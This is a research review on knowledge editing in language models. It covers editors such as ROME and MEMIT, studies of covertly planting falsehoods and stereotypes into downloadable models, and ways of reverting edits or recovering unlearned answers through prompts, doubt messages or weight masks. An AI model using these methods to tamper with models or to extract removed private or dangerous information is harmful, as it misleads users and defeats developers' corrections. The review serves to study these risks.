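# Questioning edited language models: exposing planted falsehoods and undoing corrections

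## What are corrective and planted edits, and what does it mean to question an edited model?

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model's answer to one factual question while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A language model is a program that continues text. It learns facts from its training text and stores them in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts go out of date and some were wrong from the start, but retraining a large model for every mistake costs too much, so editing offers a cheaper way to correct them. Editing can also be used to put a falsehood into a model on purpose. In either case, the model's earlier answer often remains in the weights.

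Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (*Misery*, author, Stephen King). A knowledge edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, written (s, r, o → o′). Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, used the edit (*Misery*, author, Stephen King → Richard Dawkins). After this edit, the model completes "The author of Misery is" with the false answer "Richard Dawkins". Stephen King is the original answer, o, and Richard Dawkins is the edited answer, o′.

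The standard editing methods store a fact in one direction only. Editing how a model completes "The author of Misery is" does not by itself change how it continues "Stephen King's novels include", and changing the second completion takes another edit.

### Ways of making an edit

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention part moves information between words and an MLP processes each word position separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on true statements, added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, mattered most. Meng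 and colleagues concluded that such an MLP works like a lookup table that takes in a vector k representing the subject and returns a vector v containing its properties.

Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites one entry in that table. For *Misery* it averages the model's internal activity at the end of the title over fifty random lead-ins, which gives k. It then searches for a v that would make the model say "Richard Dawkins", with a penalty for disturbing how the model completes "Misery is a". Last, it changes a single weight matrix W:

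W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is a statistic of typical keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The product W′k is exactly v. For another subject with key k₂, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which is small when the two keys have little in common. The edited matrix is the old matrix plus one column times one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also writes it in this form.

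*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which does the same for thousands of facts at once. It spreads each change roughly equally over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). ROME forces the new entry to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new entries, so it may store a single new fact a little less firmly. The choice of layers is less settled than the tracing experiments suggest. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites later work in which the layers picked by tracing did not always give the best edits, and goes back to choosing layers by trial.

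MEND trains a second, smaller network to do the editing. Ordinary training on the sentence "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" would produce a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the weights, but adjustments based on a single example tend to overfit. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained editor networks on many edits to turn that raw gradient into a better-targeted one. Once the editor networks are trained, each new edit takes one pass.

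SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. A classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small separate model answers; otherwise the original model does. An edit therefore takes effect only if the classifier recognises the question as in scope.

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts the new fact into the prompt, usually with worked examples of how to apply it. Ma and colleagues used sixteen examples per edit. The edit lasts as long as the text stays in the prompt.

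### How researchers score an edit

*Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the edited answer to the question the editor targeted. Papers count this in different ways. On CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, an edit succeeds if the model assigns o′ a higher probability than o, so "Richard Dawkins" only has to be slightly more probable than "Stephen King". On zsRE, an older question-answering set, o′ has to be the model's single most probable continuation. Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the edited answer to appear in the text the model wrote.

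*Generalisation* repeats the test with paraphrases, such as "Who wrote Misery?". *Specificity* tests the model on neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. The model should still answer "Stephen King" when asked "Who wrote Carrie?", and the edit fails if the model now names Dawkins as the author of every horror novel.

On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately, ROME reached 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalisation to paraphrases and 75.4% specificity on neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. MEND had similar efficacy (99.1%) but only 65.4% generalisation and 37.9% specificity. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still had 98.9% efficacy, while ROME, applied one fact after another, had dropped to 50.2%.

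All of these scores come from exchanges with one question and one answer. A model that answers "Richard Dawkins" to the target question and its paraphrases gets full marks, whatever it would say if the user objected.

### Corrective, removal and planted edits

A corrective edit is one that a model's developer or owner makes to fix a wrong, outdated or unsafe answer. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses MEND to correct models that answer questions about medical images.

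A removal edit is a corrective edit that must also prevent anyone from recovering the original answer, o. That answer might be a private person's home address or a step in making a toxin. The edited answer, o′, may be a refusal or harmless filler, and its wording hardly matters. Success depends entirely on whether o can still be recovered, but none of the standard scores measures o once o′ has become more likely.

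A planted edit puts a falsehood or a bias into a model without its users' knowledge. The *Misery* edit would be a planted edit if a supplier secretly made it and then passed the model on.

The same algorithm makes all three. ROME's formula takes a key and a value, and nothing in it depends on whether the value is true or who chose it. In tests with 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT inserted real-world facts from zsRE with 96.7% efficacy and false statements from CounterFact with 98.9%, though by the looser count described above. Both papers by Meng and his co-workers warn that a malicious user could insert false information with their method. CounterFact uses false statements because a model rarely believes them beforehand, so a success must come from the edit. Much of the published evidence on how well editors correct models therefore comes from tests of how well they plant falsehoods.

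### Does planting work?

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested planting directly. They generated false claims with jailbreak prompts (inputs that get round a model's safety training), and people and models such as GPT-4 checked the claims. GPT-4 then turned each claim into a triple with test questions. Some claims were commonsense, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others, which they call long-tail, used rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

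The targets were five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all with safety training. The methods were ROME, fine-tuning (further ordinary training) of a single layer, and a plain form of in-context editing without worked examples. After each edit, Chen and colleagues asked the target question ("What do vaccines contain?"), a rephrasing, and a question testing what they call portability, whether the edit carries over to an implication or another name for the subject ("What do immunizations contain?"). They counted the answers that matched the planted claim. Efficacy came out as follows, in per cent, with the commonsense figure before the long-tail one:

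| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

Before editing, the models gave the false answer to between 0 and 5% of these questions, so the edits account for nearly all of each figure. In-context editing worked best on four of the five models, but it is the least useful method for someone who wants to distribute a tampered model, because the falsehood is in the prompt, not the weights. The two methods that change the weights often worked, but unevenly. For example, fine-tuning planted 88% of commonsense claims in Llama3-8b and 29% in Mistral-v0.1-7b.

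Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail falsehoods are harder to plant. Their results on the direct question support this only weakly, since the long-tail score is higher in six of the fifteen cells above. The gap is clearer in portability, where the long-tail score is lower in all fifteen combinations. With ROME on Llama3-8b, it falls from 72% to 29%. A model may repeat an obscure planted fact when asked about it directly, while its related knowledge stays mostly unchanged.

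The bias edits drew on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that tempt a model into a stereotype when the right answer is "unknown". One planted sentence reads "Poor performer in math is female". In Llama3-8b, ROME raised the share of answers that followed the planted stereotypes from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. Some models were already heavily biased before editing, such as Alpaca-7b, which gave the gender-stereotyped answer 76% of the time. ROME also increased bias beyond the planted sentence. Averaged over five sentences about gender, each planted separately, it raised Llama3-8b's rate of biased answers from about 64% to 86% on gender questions in general and from about 30% to 51% on race questions. In-context editing barely changed these wider rates.

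The evidence is thinner for the third claim, that such edits are stealthy. Chen and colleagues ran Llama3-8b on four general benchmarks after a single edit and averaged the results over five edits. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions used to test general knowledge, fell from 62.4% to 61.1% after ROME planted a falsehood, and to 59.9% after ROME made an honest correction. Scores on school mathematics and textual inference stayed within half a point. Benchmarks like these therefore don't distinguish edited models from unedited ones, or planted edits from corrective ones. However, this test covered only one small model and one edit at a time. The bias results also weaken the claim, because an auditor who ran BBQ on a model with a planted stereotype would see a jump of about twenty points. The case for stealth is therefore good for an isolated false fact but weak for a planted bias.

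### How a planted edit could reach users

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these techniques pose a serious and neglected safety risk. Free software libraries offer ready-made editors with example code. Editing is also fast. Changing ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model takes MEMIT almost 170 seconds and a trained MEND under seven. Platforms such as Hugging Face let anyone download a model, alter it and upload the result, without checking that the model was trained as its page describes.

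In the scenario Youssef and colleagues describe, someone publishes a model and claims, perhaps truthfully, to have trained it further on a large and varied news dataset so that it summarises articles better. The same person has also edited in a few facts that favour a political view, and may have given the model a name close to the original's. Users who get a wrong answer attribute it to the ordinary unreliability of language models. Youssef and colleagues rate people who build or fine-tune models as hard to fool, people who run a downloaded model as moderately exposed, and people who read the model's output as the most exposed. These readers may not know that a model was involved, and they have no model to question.

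Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. One is that editing ruins models. Certain single ROME edits do make a model collapse, and damage accumulates as more edits are made. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J entered a phase of catastrophic forgetting after roughly 1,400 successive MEMIT edits. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses, and that most of the known side effects occur with methods in the ROME and MEMIT family. A simpler reply is that an attacker who wants to plant a handful of falsehoods needs far fewer than 1,400 edits.

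Some important users are exposed to planted edits, even if most people use proprietary assistants whose makers control the weights. Journalists and privacy-conscious organisations prefer models they can run themselves, and an employee with access could edit a proprietary model too. It is unclear how many users are exposed.

The last objection is that editing adds no new problem, because unedited models already contain bias, falsehoods and possibly backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). Youssef and colleagues respond that detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a targeted edit may not leave. This seems right for a single false fact, but for bias it is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, in which one sentence left a broad and measurable pattern.

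We lack a case from outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues say only that they expect someone may already have exploited editing in this way.

### Questioning, and what the questioner can see

Questioning an edited model means sending it messages, as any user could, to find out whether it will drop the edited answer and return to the original one. That return is called reversion. The questioner may paraphrase, put the question after a long passage about the subject, or talk around the topic for several turns. The questioner can also challenge the answer more directly with a follow-up message called a doubt prompt. Ma and colleagues used two of these. One insists that the answer must be something else and asks the model to think again. The other asserts the original answer, so only a questioner who already knows or suspects that Stephen King wrote *Misery* can use it. They scored the replies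 on accuracy, the share that contain o′, and on reversion, the share that contain o. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can abandon Dawkins and name somebody else.

In their *Misery* dialogue, GPT-4 raised the doubt indirectly, by bringing up Dawkins's profession. It was playing an ordinary user, with at most five turns, and had been told not to give the answer away. The edited model correctly recalled that Dawkins is a biologist, then contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

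How far a questioner gets depends partly on access, which comes in three levels:

- Chat only. The questioner sees the text of the replies. This is the position of most people who use an assistant over the internet. They can ask again as often as they like and count the answers.
- Chat with probabilities. The questioner also sees how likely the model finds each possible next word, which some programming interfaces report. "Stephen King" may be climbing after each challenge while the reply still says "Richard Dawkins", and at this level that shows.
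- Full weights. The questioner has the model itself, as anyone does who downloads an open one, and can read its internal states, inspect its matrices or change them. The detectors of edits that Youssef and colleagues review work from internal states and output probabilities, so chat alone cannot feed them.

A company that downloads a suspect model has its full weights and can run several tests, of which questioning is the easiest, while customers of the company's chatbot can only chat with it. If a developer corrects a model and offers it only as a chat service, the correction has to withstand only questioning through chat. If the developer publishes the weights, it has to withstand tests at every level of access. An in-context edit leaves the weights unchanged and puts the falsehood in the prompt. Youssef and colleagues note that an attacker could insert one by tampering with a user's messages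 on their way to a remote model.

An auditor who recovers the answer "Stephen King" from a suspect model has a clue that someone may have planted a falsehood in it. The same messages can also make a model repeat an error that its developer corrected or a home address that its developer removed.

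## Why does an edited model still hold the original answer?

Questioning can bring back an original answer only if something in the edited model still supports it. Under the erasure hypothesis, a knowledge edit overwrites the stored association, so the model no longer contains the original answer. Under the suppression hypothesis, the association survives, but the edit adds a stronger signal that keeps the original answer from reaching the output.

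Both hypotheses fit a model that answers "Richard Dawkins" when asked who wrote *Misery*, but they predict different responses to a doubt prompt that doesn't mention Stephen King. If the edit erased the original answer, the model should name King no more often than any other famous novelist. If the edit only suppressed it, the model should name him more often than the others. Suppression also implies that anything that weakens the new signal could bring back the original answers to many edited facts at once, without supplying any of them. Under erasure, no general method could do this, because each answer would have to come from outside the model.

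ROME grew out of a view closer to erasure, in which the middle-layer MLPs work as a lookup table and rewriting the right entry replaces the fact. Meng and colleagues added that later attention copies the table's output to the end of the sentence, and conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact.

### What a rank-one edit leaves in place

ROME's change to the weight matrix is a rank-one update, meaning one column, a, times one row, bᵀ:

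W′ = W + abᵀ

Here a is the new value minus the old one. For any input x, the edited layer outputs W′x = Wx + (bᵀx)a, where bᵀx measures how closely x resembles the subject's key. For the key itself, bᵀx equals 1, so in that layer the edit does replace the old value for that key.

ROME changes one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word. Tracing data from Meng and colleagues suggest that a single layer seldom carries a whole fact. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most useful single MLP contribution recovered 6.6 points, about a third of the loss.

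An edit can change a model's answer without changing the original answer's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "Stephen King" at 10 and "Richard Dawkins" at 4. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so King is about 400 times as likely as Dawkins. If the edit adds 9 to Dawkins's score, Dawkins becomes about 20 times as likely as King, and King's probability falls to roughly 5% although his score is still 10.

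The size of this boost depends on the text before the subject's name, because that text changes x. ROME's key is an average over random lead-ins, and the text in a real conversation will be different. If the boost is only half as large, Dawkins scores 8.5 and King leads again.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a recovery prefix, a learned input placed before a question to steer an edited model towards its original answers. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix cut the size of the update's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama3-8B. It also restored the unedited model's top answer for about 80% of the facts it was not trained on. But the contribution shrank by a comparable amount for the facts it failed to recover. Weakening the edit is therefore not enough to restore the original answer, and something else in the model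 must still favour it.

An edit can succeed even in a layer that took no part in recalling the fact. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and changed one MLP layer's activity along a single, well-chosen direction to match its activity for "The Colosseum is in". The model answered "Rome". When they copied over the layer's entire activity instead, the answer's score hardly moved, so the layer had not been carrying the city. The chosen direction combined two unrelated parts of the activity, one that differs between the two buildings but affects nothing downstream and one that can change the answer but normally stays constant. They also found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL are nearly equivalent to this kind of intervention. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found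 or overwrote the stored fact.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether a single intervention can recover many original answers. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights under the ones and sets the rest to zero.

Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits with facts from CounterFact. In training, they applied the same mask to each edit's matrix in turn and updated only the mask. The training objective rewarded masks that put the original answer well ahead of the edited one and kept the model's next-word probabilities close to those of the unedited model, and it penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the weights. They then tested the finished mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they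 edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on just one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other edits.

The table gives the results on unseen edits. "Reversal" is the share of edits after which the original answer is more probable than the edited one. "Same top word" is the share of edits for which the model's most probable next word matches the unedited model's.

| Editor | Model (parameters) | Weights removed from the layer | Reversal | Same top word |
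|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, reversal was at most 7.2%, and below 2% in five of the six cases.

These results are hard to explain if editing erases the original answer. The mask is one fixed pattern, with no room for thousands of separate answers, and it deletes weights without restoring their earlier values, so the information that brings back the original answer has to come from the rest of the model. The mask may have learned a shortcut of favouring common answers, because the training and test edits shared ten relations and drew on only about 200 different original answers. Holmov and colleagues therefore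 tried 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations, and the same masks reversed 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. The 77% is good evidence against a shortcut, but the 59% is weaker evidence because reversal compares only two candidates, and a model with no memory of the fact might put the original first about half the time once the edit stopped working.

In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed weights whose updates were about a tenth of the average size, mostly in a few of the layer's output dimensions. Zeroing the weights that ROME had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits, but this removed 30% of the matrix and requires the original matrix for comparison. Edits can also be reversed using the edited matrix's singular values, without a trained mask.

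Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across types of relation. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which fits a shared mechanism. But "need" is too strong, since more than a third of edits still succeeded. Removing a tenth of the matrix might also hinder editing for other reasons. Testing a random mask of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

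### How the new answer wins

To find where the edited answer gains its lead, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer adds to an answer's score, using the logit lens, which converts a layer's internal output into word scores. In GPT-2 XL, the contribution at the layer ROME edited rose from its usual 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then added far more to the edited answer than they normally add to the original one. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and the surge came later, from attention in layers 19 to 21. In both models, the contributions of later MLPs followed a similar pattern for edited and original facts. MEMIT made smaller changes in each layer it edited, but together they led to a similar surge in attention's contribution.

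Holmov and colleagues call this over-attention. The edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, later attention layers pick it up, and the edited answer overrides the original even though the MLPs still process the original. Applying the mask removed the attention surge and left the later MLPs largely unchanged. The effect is clearest in GPT-2 XL, where ROME gave the edited answer an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answer before editing. In LLaMA-3.2 the corresponding probabilities were about 0.0002 and 0.00002, an eightfold rise that hardly makes the edited answer dominant.

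A separate analysis, *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026), supports the role of attention but gives the MLPs a larger part. It compared each layer's contribution before and after successful edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing. With all four methods, attention in the middle and later layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs both contributed less to the original answer than before, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the MLPs work as they did before the edit. The smaller contribution could mean that a layer now suppresses the original answer or that it recalls the answer less well. The second would be partial erasure.

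### Superficial editing

Holmov and colleagues brought answers back by changing weights, while Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used only text in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the edited answer to the plain question but returns to the original when a certain kind of text comes first. In their example, a corrective edit changes the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model correctly completes a sentence about who is president, but gives the old answer if the sentence follows the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

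They used three kinds of opening text:

- a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, at most three sentences long
- the original answer's name, repeated several times
- a question that states the original fact, like the one about Biden

The tests covered seven editors on Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Three of the editors, PMET, r-ROME (a repaired ROME) and AlphaEdit, are later methods related to ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit restricts its updates to avoid changing other stored facts. All seven editors scored between 95% and 100% on efficacy in Llama3-8B with CounterFact facts. The table shows how often, in per cent, the same models returned to the original answer.

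| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question stating the original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| r-ROME | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These figures do not show how often edits fail in general, because the test cases were chosen for their weakness. Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model gave correctly, edited them with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the cases where a probe made the model revert under one of the three. The table is more useful for comparing editors. PMET and AlphaEdit were not used to select the cases, yet models edited with them reverted more often than those edited with ROME or MEMIT when the probe was a summary or a repeated name.

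Every probe also contains the original answer, so a model that outputs "Joe Biden" after several repetitions of his name might be recalling the fact or copying the name from the prompt. Repeating a plausible third name, such as "Barack Obama", would help distinguish recall from copying. Holmov and colleagues' mask avoids this problem because it doesn't use a name.

Xie and colleagues traced reversion inside the model by running it with and without the probe and copying internal states from one run to the other. In the earlier layers, at the subject's name, the probe hindered the build-up of the edited answer but did little to strengthen the original. The rank-one formula would lead us to expect this if the probe shifted the subject's key. In the later layers, at the end of the sentence, certain attention layers caused the original answer to overtake the edited one.

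Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that most strongly favoured the original answer. In Llama3-8B edited with ROME, the original answer's probability under the probes fell from 57% to 36%, and the edited answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The original answer remained more probable than the edited one in all three models, with both ROME and MEMIT, so these heads explain only part of the effect.

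Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into its left singular vectors, the basic directions that the head can write in, and looked for those that carried the original answer. In six heads, the most important 5% of directions put the original answer among the five most likely words in 6% to 64% of cases, against 0% to 6% for the edited answer. This gap is partly due to how they chose the directions, which was by how much removing them weakened the original answer. Removing the directions is a better test, and it lowered the original answer's probability from 61% to 53%, or to 49% when they removed 10% of the directions.

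In Holmov and colleagues' account, later attention carries the edited answer, while in this one it carries the original. Both accounts can be right if later attention passes on whichever signal is stronger and the preceding text helps determine which one that is.

Xie and colleagues then applied the same analysis to unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to stop revealing information about a chosen target. They trained LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) separately on each of 50 targets from the RWKU benchmark, using gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. For each question the model now refused to answer, they searched for text that would bring the answer back when added to the question. After filtering, 50 examples from 26 targets remained. Some later attention heads still favoured the lost answer, and removing the top 10% of their directions cut the answer's average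 probability from 54% to 29%. In these examples the model had learned to refuse, but the information was still recoverable. Because they kept only successful attacks, the experiment doesn't show how often lost answers can be recovered.

### Does a recovered answer prove that the fact survived?

Baser and colleagues warn that recovering an answer does not show that the earlier knowledge remains intact in any particular internal representation. In their experiments, the prefixes they trained on edited models did more than uncover the old state. They also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, and made the original answer more probable in edited models than it had been before the edit.

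Those gains in unedited models fit a wider pattern of models failing to produce facts they contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and distinguished the facts a model has encoded from those it can recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts it had encoded but could not give directly. Even in an unedited model, failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

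*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives evidence against the idea that removing an edit simply uncovers the original answer. When further training removed an edit, the model did not necessarily return to the original answer and often gave a more common word of the same kind. In one case, an edit had changed the answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after further training the model answered "London". This evidence comes from reading individual examples, and the further training may itself have disturbed the original fact.

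A model might also work out the original answer from related facts. Even if an edit had erased the association behind "The author of Misery is", the untouched association behind "Stephen King's novels include" could still lead the model back to King when a user expresses doubt. This would explain how a model can revert even when the edit has erased the association it targeted. For a removal edit, it makes no difference whether the model remembers a home address or reconstructs it, since the address is exposed either way.

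Some of the "original answers" in these experiments may never have been the model's answers. CounterFact supplies a true answer for each fact, and Holmov and colleagues count a reversal when that answer beats the edited one. But Baser and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 21.7% of their test questions correctly, and Llama3-8B 52.8%. The "same top word" score is a useful check because it compares the model with its own earlier behaviour, right or wrong. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only facts the model already got right.

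The evidence for suppression is strongest for ROME, MEMIT and closely related methods. SERAC and in-context editing leave the original weights unchanged, so a model edited with them would be expected to keep the original answer. Xie and colleagues report reversions with MEND but do not trace the cause, and Holmov and colleagues did not test MEND.

Most of the edits were also counterfactual, replacing a true answer with a false one. That suits a test of planted falsehoods, but a corrective edit usually does the reverse. The rest of the model's knowledge may then support the new answer better or, if the old answer was in its training text for years, worse. These experiments don't show which. They also used small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the 14-billion version of Qwen2.5, the largest model tested, MEMIT edits reverted after a Wikipedia summary in 74% of the selected cases,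 compared with 35% in the 7-billion version, but two sizes of one model are too few to show a trend.

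## How often does questioning bring the original answer back?

Published reversion rates run from about 2%, when a questioner only rephrases the question, to about 80%, when a computer search builds the input. These rates measure different things, since some count every edit, including edits to facts the model never knew, while others compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. It also matters whether the questioner's message contains the original answer, because a model can then repeat that answer without recalling it.

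### Ordinary conversation

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested a mild form of pressure, conversation about related topics. They took 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, had GPT-4 talk to the edited models, and had human annotators read the dialogues. In 38% of the dialogues, the model returned to the original answer. In another 22%, it retracted the edited answer without settling on either answer. The annotators also found obvious fabrications in 78% of the dialogues, and in 16% the model described something real as fictional.

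The 38% comes from only 50 dialogues, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The questioner's script is a bigger problem. GPT-4 was not supposed to give the answer away, but the last of its instructions was to ask whether the original or the edited answer was right. In the example Ma and colleagues gave it, an edit has turned the basketball player Jordan into a baseball player, and the last question names both sports. A model picking at random would revert half the time, so some of the 38% may be guesses. Dialogues with unedited models would help settle this. Ma and colleagues show one, about *Misery*, in which the unedited model stuck to the true author.

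A second experiment used fixed inputs and 2,000 CounterFact edits per method, each made separately. Ma and colleagues deleted the original answer from a Wikipedia passage of about 300 words on the subject, then placed the passage before the question. In a harder version, they replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun, so the model had to work out what "it" referred to. They also turned the question into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat as percentages rounded to whole numbers, with accuracy (how often the edited answer appears) before reversion (how often the original does).

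| Input | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target question | 100 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| Paraphrase | 75 / 2 | 78 / 2 | 98 / 10 | 98 / 1 |
| Fill in the blank | 67 / 8 | 73 / 6 | 1 / 29 | 98 / 17 |
| Passage, then question | 56 / 26 | 81 / 15 | 71 / 10 | 93 / 8 |
| Passage, then question with pronoun | 21 / 35 | 40 / 27 | 5 / 43 | 84 / 9 |
| Doubt prompts | 17 / 41 | 24 / 34 | 9 / 41 | 1 / 49 |

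The two passage rows are the cleanest evidence in the table, since nobody in those tests mentions the original answer or objects to the edited one. A relevant passage alone brought back the original answer for 26% of ROME edits and 15% of MEMIT edits, and the pronoun raised these figures to 35% and 27%. SERAC instead failed because its classifier did not recognise the fill-in-the-blank questions as covered by a stored edit, so the unedited model answered them.

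These percentages understate how much of the model's earlier knowledge came back, because the model did not know all the facts before editing. Unedited Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer to only 31.8% of the plain CounterFact questions, or 57.0% when worked examples showed it what kind of answer to give. KN, an older editor that changes individual units in the MLPs, provides a rough baseline. Only 2.3% of its edits succeeded, so its models were close to unedited, although failed edits still change the weights. KN's models gave the original answer 51% of the time after the passage and 43% with the pronoun. ROME's models gave it about half as often as KN's after the passage and about four-fifths as often with the pronoun.

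Facts that people often ask about may be harder to edit. Ma and colleagues sorted the CounterFact facts by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page and by the subject's number of links in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the most visited subjects, success on paraphrases was around 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT. For the most connected subjects, the gaps were 21 and 13 points. CounterFact and zsRE contain fewer popular subjects than ordinary question-answering benchmarks. These gaps reflect lost edits rather than reversion, but they suggest that the rates in the table would be worse for well-known facts.

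### What the doubt prompts contained

The last row of the table combines the two doubt prompts, one that only raises an objection and one that also names the original answer. Both begin with the edited statement. Before asking for the answer again, the second prompt also includes a reply written for the model, with the words "Yes! you are right" and an apology, so the model is continuing a text in which it appears to have already conceded.

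Ma and colleagues report one pair of figures for the two prompts combined. If those figures are a plain average, a model that always repeated the original answer when the second prompt named it, and never recovered it after the first, would score 50% on reversion. None of their reversion rates after doubt prompts exceeds 49.3%, for any editor, model or dataset. On zsRE, unedited Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer to 20.9% of plain questions, while edited versions gave it to between 35% and 47% after the doubt prompts. Plain questions don't bring out everything a model knows, so these results don't prove that the models copied the answer from the prompt, but they make it a serious possibility.

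Llama-2-13B-chat kept the edited answer after the doubt prompts more often than the smaller model, in 45% of ROME edits and 59% of MEMIT edits, but it also reverted slightly more often, in 43% and 39%. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-J on ordinary updates like those a developer would make, using real changes in the world between 2021 and 2023. After the doubt prompts, GPT-J kept the new answer in 46% of cases with ROME, 43% with MEMIT and 2% with IKE, and reverted to the original in 32%, 35% and 27%. This is the closest evidence on corrective edits, and it gives no sign that a true new answer survives the doubt prompts much more often than a false one. A related passage without any objection caused far less reversion, 6% for ROME and 10% for MEMIT.

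Cao and colleagues report separate scores for the two kinds of doubt, using 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. DI appears to be the score for the prompt that only objects, and DII the score for the prompt that names the original answer. The table shows the percentage of edits that survived.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, objection only | GPT-2 XL, original named | LLaMA2-7B, objection only | LLaMA2-7B, original named |
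|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SAKE | 99 | 99 | 92 | 96 |
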